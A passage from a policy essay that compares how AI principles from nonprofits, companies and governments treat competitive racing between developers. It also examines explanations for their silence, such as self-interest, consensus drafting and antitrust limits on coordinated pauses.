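The table classifies the documents by who wrote them and by whether they discuss AI far more capable than today's. It covers only the headings of the principles in the Montreal Declaration, *Ethically Aligned Design* and the four company lists.

| Document | Author | Far more capable AI? | Treatment of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | Nonprofit | Yes | Hazard |
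| Statement on AI Risk, 2023 | Nonprofit | Yes | Silence |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Nonprofit | Yes | Silence |
| Montreal Declaration, 2018 | University-led group | No | Silence |
| *Ethically Aligned Design*, 2019 | Professional society | No | Silence |
| Partnership on AI tenets, 2016 | Nonprofit founded by companies | No | Silence |
| Microsoft, IBM, Meta and Amazon lists | Companies | No | Silence |
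| Google's principles, 2018 | Company | No | Silence |
| Google's principles, 2025 | Company | No | Silence |
| Google's blog post, 2025 | Company | Yes | Contest, between states |
| Anthropic's *Core Views*, 2023 | Company | Yes | Hazard |
| Anthropic's company values | Company | Yes | Contest, over safety |

Nonprofit status is a poor predictor of whether a document mentions competitive racing. Concern with advanced AI is a better one, since every document that mentions a race also anticipates much more powerful systems. This makes sense because a company can withdraw a biased hiring tool it released too early, but may get no second chance if it rushes out a system that could escape human control. More powerful systems also offer greater rewards, which gives developers more reason to hurry.

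Whether a nonprofit or a company wrote a document doesn't perfectly predict whether it mentions competition. Nonprofits organised the Statement on AI Risk and the Statement on Superintelligence, but neither statement mentions it. Each is a single sentence, and the organisers wanted as many signatures as possible, so any extra idea could have put off a possible signatory.

These are well-known documents, not a random sample, and two of the four mentions come from Anthropic, so we can't use the table to estimate how common such mentions are. The pattern might instead be due to format. *Core Views* and Google's blog post are continuous prose, which leaves room for argument, while most of the documents that don't mention competition are lists. Google's two texts of February 2025 fit both explanations, since the blog post discusses both competition and artificial general intelligence, and the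 principles published with it discuss neither.

A list of principles about advanced AI is a better test, because it helps show whether form or subject explains the omission of races. The Asilomar AI Principles are such a list, and two of the 23 short items are about races. OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which is also brief and about very powerful AI, warns of a race too. Two documents are weak evidence, but they suggest that writers don't need much space to mention a race if they are thinking about systems worth racing for.

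## How government and intergovernmental principles treat competition

Governments rarely mention racing in their principles for AI. This has mostly remained true since they began to worry about AI far more capable than today's, although every nonprofit or company document that mentioned a race also anticipated such systems. Unlike the others, the few public texts that do mention a race did not need a group of governments to agree on the wording.

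### Competition as something to encourage

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members include the United States, Japan and much of Europe, issued the first intergovernmental AI principles. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has five principles, from inclusive growth to accountability, and five recommendations on national policy. It has no legal force, although members are supposed to do their best to follow it.

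The Recommendation uses the word "competition" three times, never in the sense of a race. It first lists competition, along with the labour market, among the things AI may disrupt, and then mentions competition law as a branch of law that already applies to AI. Finally, it calls on governments to review their rules "to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI", where the concern is that markets may have too little competition rather than too much.

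The preamble's hope of "turning AI trustworthiness into a competitive parameter in the global marketplace" is harder to classify. It is close to what Anthropic means by a race to the top. The phrase implies rivals competing on safety, so a generous reader could classify it as race as contest. It counts as silence here because it treats trustworthiness as a selling point and names no rivals. Nothing in the text suggests that competition might also make AI less trustworthy.

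The OECD added nothing about racing when it revised the Recommendation in May 2024, even though ChatGPT had been out for well over a year and its success had set off an obvious rush among developers. The revision was meant to keep up with generative AI. It added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm, along with passages on misinformation and the environment.

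UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which its member states adopted in 2021, also treats competition as a market issue. It calls on governments to keep markets competitive and stop dominant firms from abusing their position. None of its ten principles is about competitive racing.

The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, from October 2023, is addressed to the organisations that build the most advanced AI systems. One of its eleven actions asks them to share information about risks and incidents with one another. This is a useful request, but the code doesn't mention that these organisations compete or that competition might make them reluctant to share.

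### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At the first international summit on AI safety, which Britain hosted in November 2023, twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories, which included the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that their developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety. The declaration doesn't discuss what might stop a developer from meeting that responsibility, such as a rival about to release a similar model.

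Kinnard's (2023) Associated Press report on the summit, *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, does mention a race, but it is "the race to contain the risks", in which governments are trying to keep up with a technology. Nobody in that race has a reason to be less careful because of a competitor, so the phrase would fail the test even if it had been in the declaration.

By the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, even catastrophic risks had disappeared from the declaration. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a shift from safety towards the spread and use of AI. The declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) covers access to AI, economic growth, science, skills and energy. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "competition", "race", "safety" or "risk". Its closest reference to danger is a remark that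 understanding "the potential security aspects" of AI remains important.

Critics found the result too generic to protect the public, according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026). But the ministry lists 92 endorsers, an unusual group that includes the United States, China, Russia, Iran, Israel and the EU.

### The Beijing Principles and China's official texts

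Chinese researchers produced a clearer statement than any of these groups of governments. One of the 15 items in the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), headed "Harmony and Cooperation", calls for a worldwide system of AI governance "so as to avoid malicious AI race". The cooperation is meant to cross both organisations and regions, so the clause seems to cover companies as well as states, though it doesn't mention weapons.

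Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting. He had also led the 2018 comparison of 27 sets of principles that filed Asilomar's "race avoiding" under collaboration, which may explain why the Beijing clause appears under cooperation too. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) quotes Zeng as saying that "only through coordination on a global scale" can people build beneficial AI. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute with government backing, released the text, but no ministry enacted it. Those endorsing it the same day included Tsinghua University, Peking University and an industry alliance. A journal reprint, *Beijing AI Principles* (2019), dates the release to 28 May, but Xinhua had reported on it by 26 May, so the drafters' own date of 25 May must be right.

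"Malicious" is an odd word for the problem, because a company that skips a test for fear of a competitor isn't acting out of malice. Read literally, the clause wouldn't cover ordinary commercial haste. The English may just be a clumsy translation of a Chinese phrase for cut-throat competition, in which case the clause would be much broader. Either way, it treats a race as a hazard. The Beijing Principles also call for research on the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, so they fit the pattern among nonprofits and companies.

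Just over three weeks later, on 17 June 2019, China published an official set of eight principles. DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’*, a translation, attributes them to an expert group, while AGORA's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an entry in a database of AI policies, records them as enacted by the central government. They share much with the Beijing Principles, including harmony, fairness and international cooperation, but not the warning about a race. The official text does use the word "malicious", but to describe harmful applications of AI. It takes much the same position on competition as the OECD, opposing monopolies and encouraging orderly competition.

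The two groups wrote separate documents, and nothing in either text shows that the official group considered the clause, let alone struck it out. But the idea was available in Beijing that month, in a text that leading national institutions had endorsed.

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, from July 2025, also doesn't mention competitive racing. Its 13 sections cover topics such as infrastructure, data, technical standards and help for developing countries.

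### An arms race in Europe and a borrowed clause in California

The EU's 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* mention a race only in the context of weapons, warning that lethal autonomous weapons could lead to an "uncontrollable arms race". They present competition between companies as an opportunity, recommending "responsible competitiveness", the idea that Europe can do well economically by making AI that people trust. A panel of 52 experts wrote the guidelines for the European Commission, which welcomed them without making them law.

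The California legislature is the only public body in this group to have endorsed a warning about developers who cut corners on safety. In 2018, both houses adopted ACR 215, a resolution introduced by Assembly member Kevin Kiley that supports all 23 Asilomar principles, including Race Avoidance and the principle against an arms race in autonomous weapons. Another resolution, ACR 96, lists the same principles in full in the version on LegiScan, a database of American bills. Such resolutions express the legislature's opinion and impose no duties.

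Legislators didn't write the clause and didn't need to discuss it separately. They could only accept or reject a finished list, most of which nobody would object to. If each principle had needed its own vote, someone might have asked whether a state that is home to many leading AI companies wanted to tell them how to compete. This is speculation, but one advantage of adopting an existing text whole is that an unusual item can pass along with the usual ones.

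### What has to go before everyone will sign

The OECD Council adopts recommendations by mutual agreement, so any member can block a text by objecting. A member can also abstain, and the recommendation then doesn't apply to it. Before the 2019 Recommendation reached the Council, an expert group of more than 50 people met four times, and a committee of government representatives then drafted the text from the group's work and approved it. An unusual sentence therefore had to get through several groups of reviewers, any of whom could ask to remove it.

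Summits are less strict, because a country that dislikes the text can decline to sign it. But the host wants signatures. Suppose 90 delegations consider a sentence saying that no country should shorten safety tests to overtake another, and all but two accept it. The sentence has 98% support, well above the 90% required at Asilomar, but the host would lose two signatures by keeping it. If the two were the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, few hosts would keep it.

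A sentence about racing is especially likely to be cut in negotiations because some participants will read it as criticism of them. Any government can endorse fairness without admitting fault, but a warning against racing implies that some country is racing, and most readers would think of the United States and China. General language about cooperation has no such implication, which may be why it is so common.

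The New Delhi declaration shows how much summit hosts care about signatures. Its publication was delayed by a day, and India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, explained why in eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026): "We are just trying to maximise the number." The declaration had over 70 signatories at that point, and he hoped for more than 80. India had reason to be careful, because the United States and Britain had refused to sign the previous summit's declaration in Paris. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that 88 countries and organisations had adopted the text when it was released, and more joined later. Brookings takes the American endorsement as a sign that Washington may support cooperation if it is voluntary and nonbinding.

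The extra day doesn't seem to have changed the wording. The Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026), from 15 January, concerns the Commission's plan to take part in the negotiation. A revised draft, recorded as the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), was circulating by 10 February. It differs from the final version only in the list of endorsers and a few corrections of spelling, grammar and punctuation. The text therefore already omitted racing at least nine days before the date on the declaration. Since this draft was a revision, negotiators could have removed a passage about competition earlier, but it is just as possible that nobody proposed one.

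The EU's expert panel provides better evidence of a deletion. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the panel, described its work in the German newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019. He and a colleague from the retailer Zalando had the job of drafting "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI, and their list included lethal autonomous weapons. By Metzinger's account, industry representatives and others who wanted a more positive document insisted on removing the phrase "red lines", and the published guidelines have only "critical concerns". This is the account of one participant who lost the argument, but it fits the text, where the warning about an arms race appears under that heading.

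In this case the description of the danger stayed in the text, but the prohibition was softened. This makes it less likely that consensus alone explains the silence on commercial racing, because a mild warning about that would presumably have stayed in too. The panel could warn of an arms race partly because its members were individual experts and none represented an army, though several worked for companies.

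### The Manchester Compact

The newest proposal may soon test this. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to secure while it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The British Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
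- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves good purposes, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

None of them mentions competition. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which the prime minister gives MPs a slightly longer version of the proposal. This version adds that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies, but it doesn't mention competition either, so the proposal counts as silent on the subject.

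The omission is striking because so much of the announcement is about speed. Burnham quoted a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He also told the MPs that people at the leading companies were becoming worried about the acceleration. But the guardrails don't address the usual reason a worried company keeps going, which is that its rivals would continue if it stopped. The third guardrail might still help, since a company that knew experts were checking its competitors would have less reason to fear that they were cutting corners. For that to work, the checks would have to cover all the companies, and the companies would need to hear the results.

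Burnham may have left competition out for diplomatic reasons. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), contrasts the proposal with President Trump's priority of winning the AI race against China, and reports that Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. Britain wants the compact signed in November 2027, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that it needs both the United States and China on board. If the compact called racing a danger, Trump would have to sign a criticism of American policy. Such a clause might also be awkward at home, because the UK government's press release *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, published in April 2026 before Burnham took office, warned of losing out in the "race for the future".

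The G20 Research Group's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) reproduces a G20 pledge that shows what is easy to agree on. The pledge dates from September, when the United States led the group, and has a blank for the signatory's name. It promises training and good jobs, and its first sentence lists "competitiveness" among the benefits of AI.

### Twenty documents compared

The table compares ten of these public texts with ten by other authors. The last column quotes each text's words about a race or, if it has none, the most relevant phrase quoted so far.

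| Document | Author type | Year | Classification | Exact words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation | Governments | 2019, revised 2024 | Silence (borderline) | "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace" |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Governments | 2021 | Silence | None |
| G7 Hiroshima code | Governments | 2023 | Silence | None |
| Bletchley Declaration | Governments | 2023 | Silence | None |
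| New Delhi declaration | Governments | 2026 | Silence | None |
| China's governance principles | Government | 2019 | Silence | None |
| China's global action plan | Government | 2025 | Silence | None |
| Manchester Compact (proposal) | Government | 2026 | Silence | None |
| EU ethics guidelines | Government-appointed experts | 2019 | Hazard (weapons) | "uncontrollable arms race" |
| California's ACR 215 | State legislature | 2018 | Hazard (developers and weapons) | Asilomar's wording |
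| *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* | Research institute | 2019 | Hazard (companies and states) | "avoid malicious AI race" |
| Asilomar AI Principles | Nonprofit | 2017 | Hazard (developers and weapons) | "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards" |
| OpenAI Charter | Nonprofit at the time | 2018 | Hazard and condition (developers) | "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" |
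| Montreal Declaration | University-led group | 2018 | Silence | None |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Nonprofit | 2025 | Silence | None |
| Microsoft's principles | Company | In use | Silence | None |
| Google's principles | Company | 2018 | Silence | "unique or more generally available" |
| Google's principles | Company | 2025 | Silence | "bold in rapidly innovating and deploying AI" |
| Google's blog post | Company | 2025 | Contest (states) | "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" |
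| Anthropic's *Core Views* | Company | 2023 | Hazard (companies and states) | "competitive races" |

Ten of the 20 documents have public authors, counting the EU panel and the California legislature, and two of those ten mention a race. So do three of the five documents by nonprofits and research bodies and two of the five by companies. If OpenAI counts as a company, the figures become two of four for nonprofits and research bodies and three of six for companies. Of the seven documents that mention a race, six treat it as a hazard and one as a contest. Only the OpenAI Charter also makes its author's duties depend on what competitors do. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first.

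This is a purposive sample. Some documents were included because they are famous, and the Beijing Principles and the California resolution were included because they mention a race, so the overall rate of seven in 20 is almost certainly too high for AI principles in general.

None of the five public documents that governments agreed on together mentions a race, while the two public documents that do mention one were produced in other ways. But the need for agreement can't be the whole explanation, because China's two texts and Burnham's proposal don't mention a race either, and each came from a single government that could have written what it liked.

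## What the same authors say about competition in other documents

China and the United States have both endorsed AI principles that don't mention racing, and both have published plans to come first in AI. Several companies also leave competitors out of their public principles but discuss them prominently in letters to officials. These governments and companies had clearly thought about competition, so ignorance can't explain why their principles omit it.

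### National plans

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017, two years before the official principles. The council treats AI as a contest between countries. In DigiChina's translation, it calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and wants China to build a first-mover advantage. It concedes that China was still behind the developed countries and sets goals of drawing level by 2020, making major breakthroughs by 2025 and becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

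The plan also asks for laws, ethical norms, and AI that is safe and controllable. The expert group that wrote the 2019 principles was helping to carry out the plan, so its members almost certainly knew about the language on competition. They were supplying the ethical part of a programme that already had a competitive part, which is a fairly innocent reason for leaving racing out. But a Chinese developer would find little guidance in the principles on what to do if careful testing put the 2030 target at risk.

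The White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) has "Winning the Race" above its title and opens with a quotation from President Trump. He argues that as "global competitors race to exploit these technologies", the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". About seven months after publishing the plan, his administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which doesn't mention racing. That declaration is a better match for the plan than the Bletchley Declaration, which President Biden's administration signed. The plan can't show what those earlier signatories thought.

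Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable" in the White House announcement (2025). Trump doesn't name the competitors in his quotation, but in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, a summary for the legal publication Lawfare, Ford (2025) describes the aim as supremacy in a race with China.

The Action Plan includes safety work, such as research on making AI systems easier to understand and control, and tests of frontier models for national security risks. It presents this work as part of staying ahead, not as something that haste could endanger. An official who agreed with the whole plan could also sign the New Delhi declaration without contradiction, because the declaration is voluntary and includes no request to slow down.

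### What four companies told the White House

Before writing the plan, the White House asked the public for advice and received more than 10,000 responses. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic replied in March 2025, and all four wrote about international competition.

OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. It pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had released a strong model in January, as evidence that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". It asked for relief from state AI laws and for the freedom to train models on copyrighted material. OpenAI argued that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones could not. Seven years earlier, OpenAI's Charter had given the danger of a race as a reason to take more time.

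About five weeks after publishing its new principles, which don't mention competitors, Google complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI and had often ignored how bad regulation could harm national competitiveness. Meta argued that models anyone can download, like its Llama models, would help the United States stay ahead of China.

Anthropic expected AI systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. It asked for tighter controls on chip exports, stronger security at AI companies, and 50 gigawatts of new electricity supply for the industry by 2027. It also wanted the government to test models for national security risks, and so gave safety more prominence than the other companies did. But it still wrote about competition with a foreign rival. None of the four companies based its case on the danger that American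 developers might push one another to rush.

These letters are lobbying, and each company used the race to support something that suited its business. Google and Anthropic both appealed to American competitiveness but drew opposite conclusions about chip exports. Google complained that existing controls burdened American cloud providers, while Anthropic wanted stricter controls. The White House had also invited such arguments by asking how to sustain and enhance America's dominance in AI. The letters are therefore good evidence that the companies knew the argument about racing, but much weaker evidence that it guided their decisions.

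Anthropic's chief executive later put a different case to policymakers. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed that outside experts test the most powerful models for four dangers:

- cyberattacks;
- biological weapons;
- loss of human control;
- automated research that could speed up the other three.

The government could then block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. Amodei bases this proposal on what the models can now do. He doesn't argue that competition makes voluntary care unreliable, although that would have been one of the best arguments for binding rules. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) did write that a commercial "race to the bottom" can make the risks worse.

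### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. American securities law requires a company that does this to describe the material risks of buying its shares, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Buyers can sue if the company misstates or omits one. A developer therefore risks a lawsuit if it leaves competitors out of its prospectus, though it can legally leave them out of its principles.

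Almost every listed company warns investors about competition, but Anthropic's warning is more informative than most because it connects competition with safety. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), the company warns that its safety measures may slow its capability gains relative to competitors and may affect revenue growth. It also discloses that it delayed training a new frontier model for more than a month while it strengthened its defences against model theft.

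Anthropic warns here that safety may harm its position against competitors, which is the reverse of the concern behind Asilomar's Race Avoidance principle, that competition may harm safety. Both concerns can be justified, and the delay of more than a month is a rare public figure for how much caution slows a developer.

Anthropic has some legal room to accept such costs. It is a public benefit corporation, according to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

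In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus as making two more claims about rivals. The first, an example of race as condition, is that Anthropic won't slow the growth of AI capabilities unless the rest of the industry does too. The second, an example of race as contest, is that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at "closing the loop", which means having AI do the research that produces better AI. These are Mowshowitz's paraphrases and are probably blunter than the original, but if they are accurate, the prospectus is more direct about competition than anything in the company's *Core Views*.

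The filing also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Nolan adds that Anthropic acknowledges this concern among its own staff. But Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety so that it will sound like a normal business.

Several journalists remarked on the length of Anthropic's risk warnings. A chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the risk section at 69,800 words, more than four times the 15,600 in Meta's when it first sold shares. But a long risk section doesn't necessarily mean that a company's technology could be catastrophic, since Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, wrote 50,400 words. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages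 of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

A commentary on the website The State of AI argues that these statements deserve more weight than Anthropic's earlier talk of danger, which had helped promote the company as the careful one, because management now makes them under legal liability to people deciding whether to buy. This is only partly right. Companies are much more likely to be penalised for omitting a risk than for listing an unnecessary one, so a cautious lawyer will include anything that might go wrong. The prospectus is strong evidence that Anthropic recognises a conflict between safety and its competitive position, but a list of risks can't show how the company will resolve it.

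### What founders wrote in private

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, made some of the founders' old emails public. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. Since it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Early in 2018, Musk told colleagues that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google" and needed immediate and dramatic action.

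OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, a couple of months after Musk's warning. The Charter warns of a race in general terms but doesn't mention that the founders had wanted to build very powerful AI before one particular company did.

The contrast is less damning than it looks. Musk left OpenAI's board before the Charter came out, and Altman's email was almost three years old by then. The founders also distrusted Google with very powerful AI, so they wanted to beat it partly for safety reasons. Emails from a lawsuit are also a poor sample of what people wrote, because each side publicises the ones that help its case.

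In February 2025, about three weeks after Google published its revised principles, The New York Times reported on a memo from Sergey Brin, a co-founder, to employees working on AI. Brin wrote that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot", referring to artificial general intelligence. He thought Google could win but would have to "turbocharge" its efforts, and he recommended working about 60 hours a week. The memo was about Google's own part in the race, which the blog post announcing the principles had left out.

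### What staff said after they left

William Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years, on teams preparing for AI that might be smarter than its makers. His *Principles for the AGI Race* says a company is racing when it does something that would otherwise be bad for other people and justifies it by claiming the world will be better off if the company wins instead of its rival. This definition closely fits Altman's email.

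Saunders's definition of a reason for racing is broader than a racing dynamic, because it doesn't require a company to expect its rivals to cut corners, or even to react. It also covers organisations with good intentions. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a passage from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. The company believes that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to cede that ground". This is a reason for racing by Saunders's definition if building such AI would otherwise be too dangerous, and it may be a correct one.

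Saunders proposes four rules for anyone in a race:

- write down in advance the conditions under which you would stop;
- keep checking how close the rivals really are;
- weigh how bad it would be for a rival to win against the risks of racing;
- make a serious attempt at alternatives, such as negotiation.

At OpenAI, Saunders "could see no serious attempt" to follow them. In a later note in the essay, Saunders gives the company partial credit for one unsuccessful alternative to racing. Saunders, whose job was to prepare for the situation in which the Charter promises that OpenAI will stop competing and assist another project, calls that promise mostly unrealistic.

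The essay also gives a rare account of how a commitment was added to a company document. When OpenAI was drafting its safety framework in 2023, the first version described models dangerous enough to threaten humanity but didn't rule out releasing them. A senior executive asked whether the staff couldn't imagine wanting to release such a model. Saunders and several others argued for a commitment not to release one, and OpenAI added it. The dispute wasn't about competitors, but it shows that people can notice and argue over what a draft leaves out.

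Other former staff have described similar pressures. Jan Leike, who had led Saunders's team, wrote on resigning in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That September, Saunders told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". The researcher Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 after less than a year. According to The State of AI, Coxon told The Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving.

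Only Coxon's remark clearly blames competitors. A complaint about "shiny products" could just as well be about pressure from customers or investors. Leike and Saunders came from the same team, so their accounts aren't fully independent. Saunders had several other reasons for leaving, including the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023.

People who resign and then write about it are bound to be unhappier than average, so their accounts can't show how common the pressure is. Their colleagues' silence doesn't show that the pressure is rare, either. According to Saunders, OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements that threatened them with the loss of shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company, and it withdrew these terms only after they became public. Former employees' accounts deserve more trust on particular events that others can check than on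 what executives were thinking. For instance, the published version of OpenAI's framework does contain the commitment that Saunders describes.

### Who reads about a contest

Sorting the texts by their intended readers brings out a clearer pattern than sorting them by author.

| Readers | Texts | Treatment of competition |
|---|---|---|
| Other governments | New Delhi declaration | Silence |
| The public | Google's 2025 principles, China's 2019 principles | Silence |
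| The public | OpenAI Charter, Anthropic's *Core Views* | Hazard; also condition in the Charter |
| Officials and industry at home | China's 2017 plan, the US Action Plan | Contest between states |
| The US government | The four companies' letters of March 2025 | Contest between states |
| Co-founders and employees | OpenAI founders' emails, Brin's memo | Contest between companies |
| Investors | Anthropic's prospectus | Contest and condition |
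| People worried about advanced AI | Saunders | Hazard |

These authors mostly describe competition as a contest when they want something that a contest would justify, such as lighter regulation or longer working hours. They describe it as a hazard mainly when writing for the public and for people already worried about AI. A frontier developer's customers usually find neither description in a standard list of principles.

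These documents serve different purposes, so it would be unfair to call all of this hypocrisy. A national plan needs goals, and a prospectus has to discuss competitors. Nobody expects a hospital's code of ethics to discuss rival hospitals, even if its managers talk about them every week. Different people may also write the documents. A company's lobbyists write its letters to the government, while other staff may write its principles, and the two groups may not have consulted each other.

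But if surgeons skipped their checks because of competition from the hospital across town, a code of ethics that left out that competition would be missing something important. Anthropic's prospectus suggests that competition affects safety in roughly this way, since it treats caution as something that can set the company back against its competitors. Readers would learn more from a principle such as "we test our models thoroughly" if they also knew how long the developer would let a competitor get ahead while the tests went on.

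## Explanations for the silence, and how well each fits

Authors who discuss competition elsewhere know about it, which leaves six plausible explanations for their silence: self-interest, antitrust law, the conventions of the genre, the need for agreement, bad timing, and a fear of making a race worse. Each would lead somewhat different authors to stay silent, so comparing documents helps narrow them down.

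### Self-interest and ethics washing

A developer that warns about racing comes close to admitting that its own conduct adds to the danger. If a company writes that competition pushes developers to skip tests, a legislator can reasonably ask which tests the company has skipped and why anyone should rely on its voluntary promises, questions that a promise to be fair does not raise.

Hagendorff makes the general argument about motives, though not about racing in particular. In his view, industry guidelines suggest to legislators that companies can govern themselves without new laws. They can also calm public criticism while a company carries on as before. His example is the Partnership on AI, whose members can point to their membership when someone proposes binding rules. Google did call for more concrete laws in 2019, but Hagendorff found its demands vague and superficial.

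Critics call this ethics washing, by analogy with greenwashing, in which a company advertises small environmental gestures to distract from its pollution. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the EU's expert panel, applied the term to the panel's own guidelines. A company engaged in ethics washing would have especially good reason to avoid mentioning racing, because doing so implies that even well-meaning companies will cut corners unless someone restrains them all.

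If self-interest explains the silence, companies should avoid mentioning competitive racing where it supports regulation and raise it where it supports the opposite. They do raise it to argue against regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this back to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the US Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's March 2025 letter to the White House mentions China more than 30 times, including in every policy proposal. Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic, which favours more regulation than most of its rivals, but the statements cited here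 are all public.

Self-interest explains the companies' silence fairly well. A communications team that routinely deletes awkward sentences would produce the same result without a conspiracy. But the Montreal Declaration doesn't mention racing either, and it came from a group with no products to protect. Self-interest also fits governments less well, because they don't have to fear regulation, although they may dislike admitting that they are racing. Nor does it fully explain Anthropic and OpenAI, which both published warnings about races.

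### What antitrust law forbids

Some companies may want to promise restraint but worry that promising it together would be illegal. Anthropic told an American government agency in 2024 that clearer antitrust rules would help determine whether and how AI labs could collaborate on safety standards.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) analyses the hardest case, an agreement between competitors to stop developing more capable models for a while. The relevant American law is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". A plaintiff has to show that there was an agreement, so a company that slows down by itself doesn't violate Section 1, even if its customers get fewer products.

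If a court finds an agreement between competitors, it usually applies the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal "per se", meaning that they don't consider any justification. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. A coordinated pause looks like an agreement to restrict output, because competitors promise one another to stop developing and releasing products.

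The companies could argue for an exception. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a case about television rights for college football, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because sports teams can't offer a contest without agreeing on some rules. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead's longer paper on the subject, notes that courts may also hesitate to condemn a kind of arrangement they have little experience with. The second argument seems better for a pause, since AI companies can make products without one.

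Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to accept safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Act is based on the premise that competition produces better results, so judges are unlikely to welcome the claim that an industry is too dangerous for competition. Felstead grants that AI may be different, because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't party to any transaction.

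The risk also depends on how the companies design the pause. Felstead compares four versions proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which the pause begins when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
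| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to stop when a model fails | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, and one developer's failure stops the others too | Easier to defend, but still works like a joint restriction |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None |

Voluntary pausing is legally safe, but a company that pauses has no assurance that its rivals will too. Commitments, notification, verification and penalties would provide that assurance, but they are also good evidence of an agreement with rivals.

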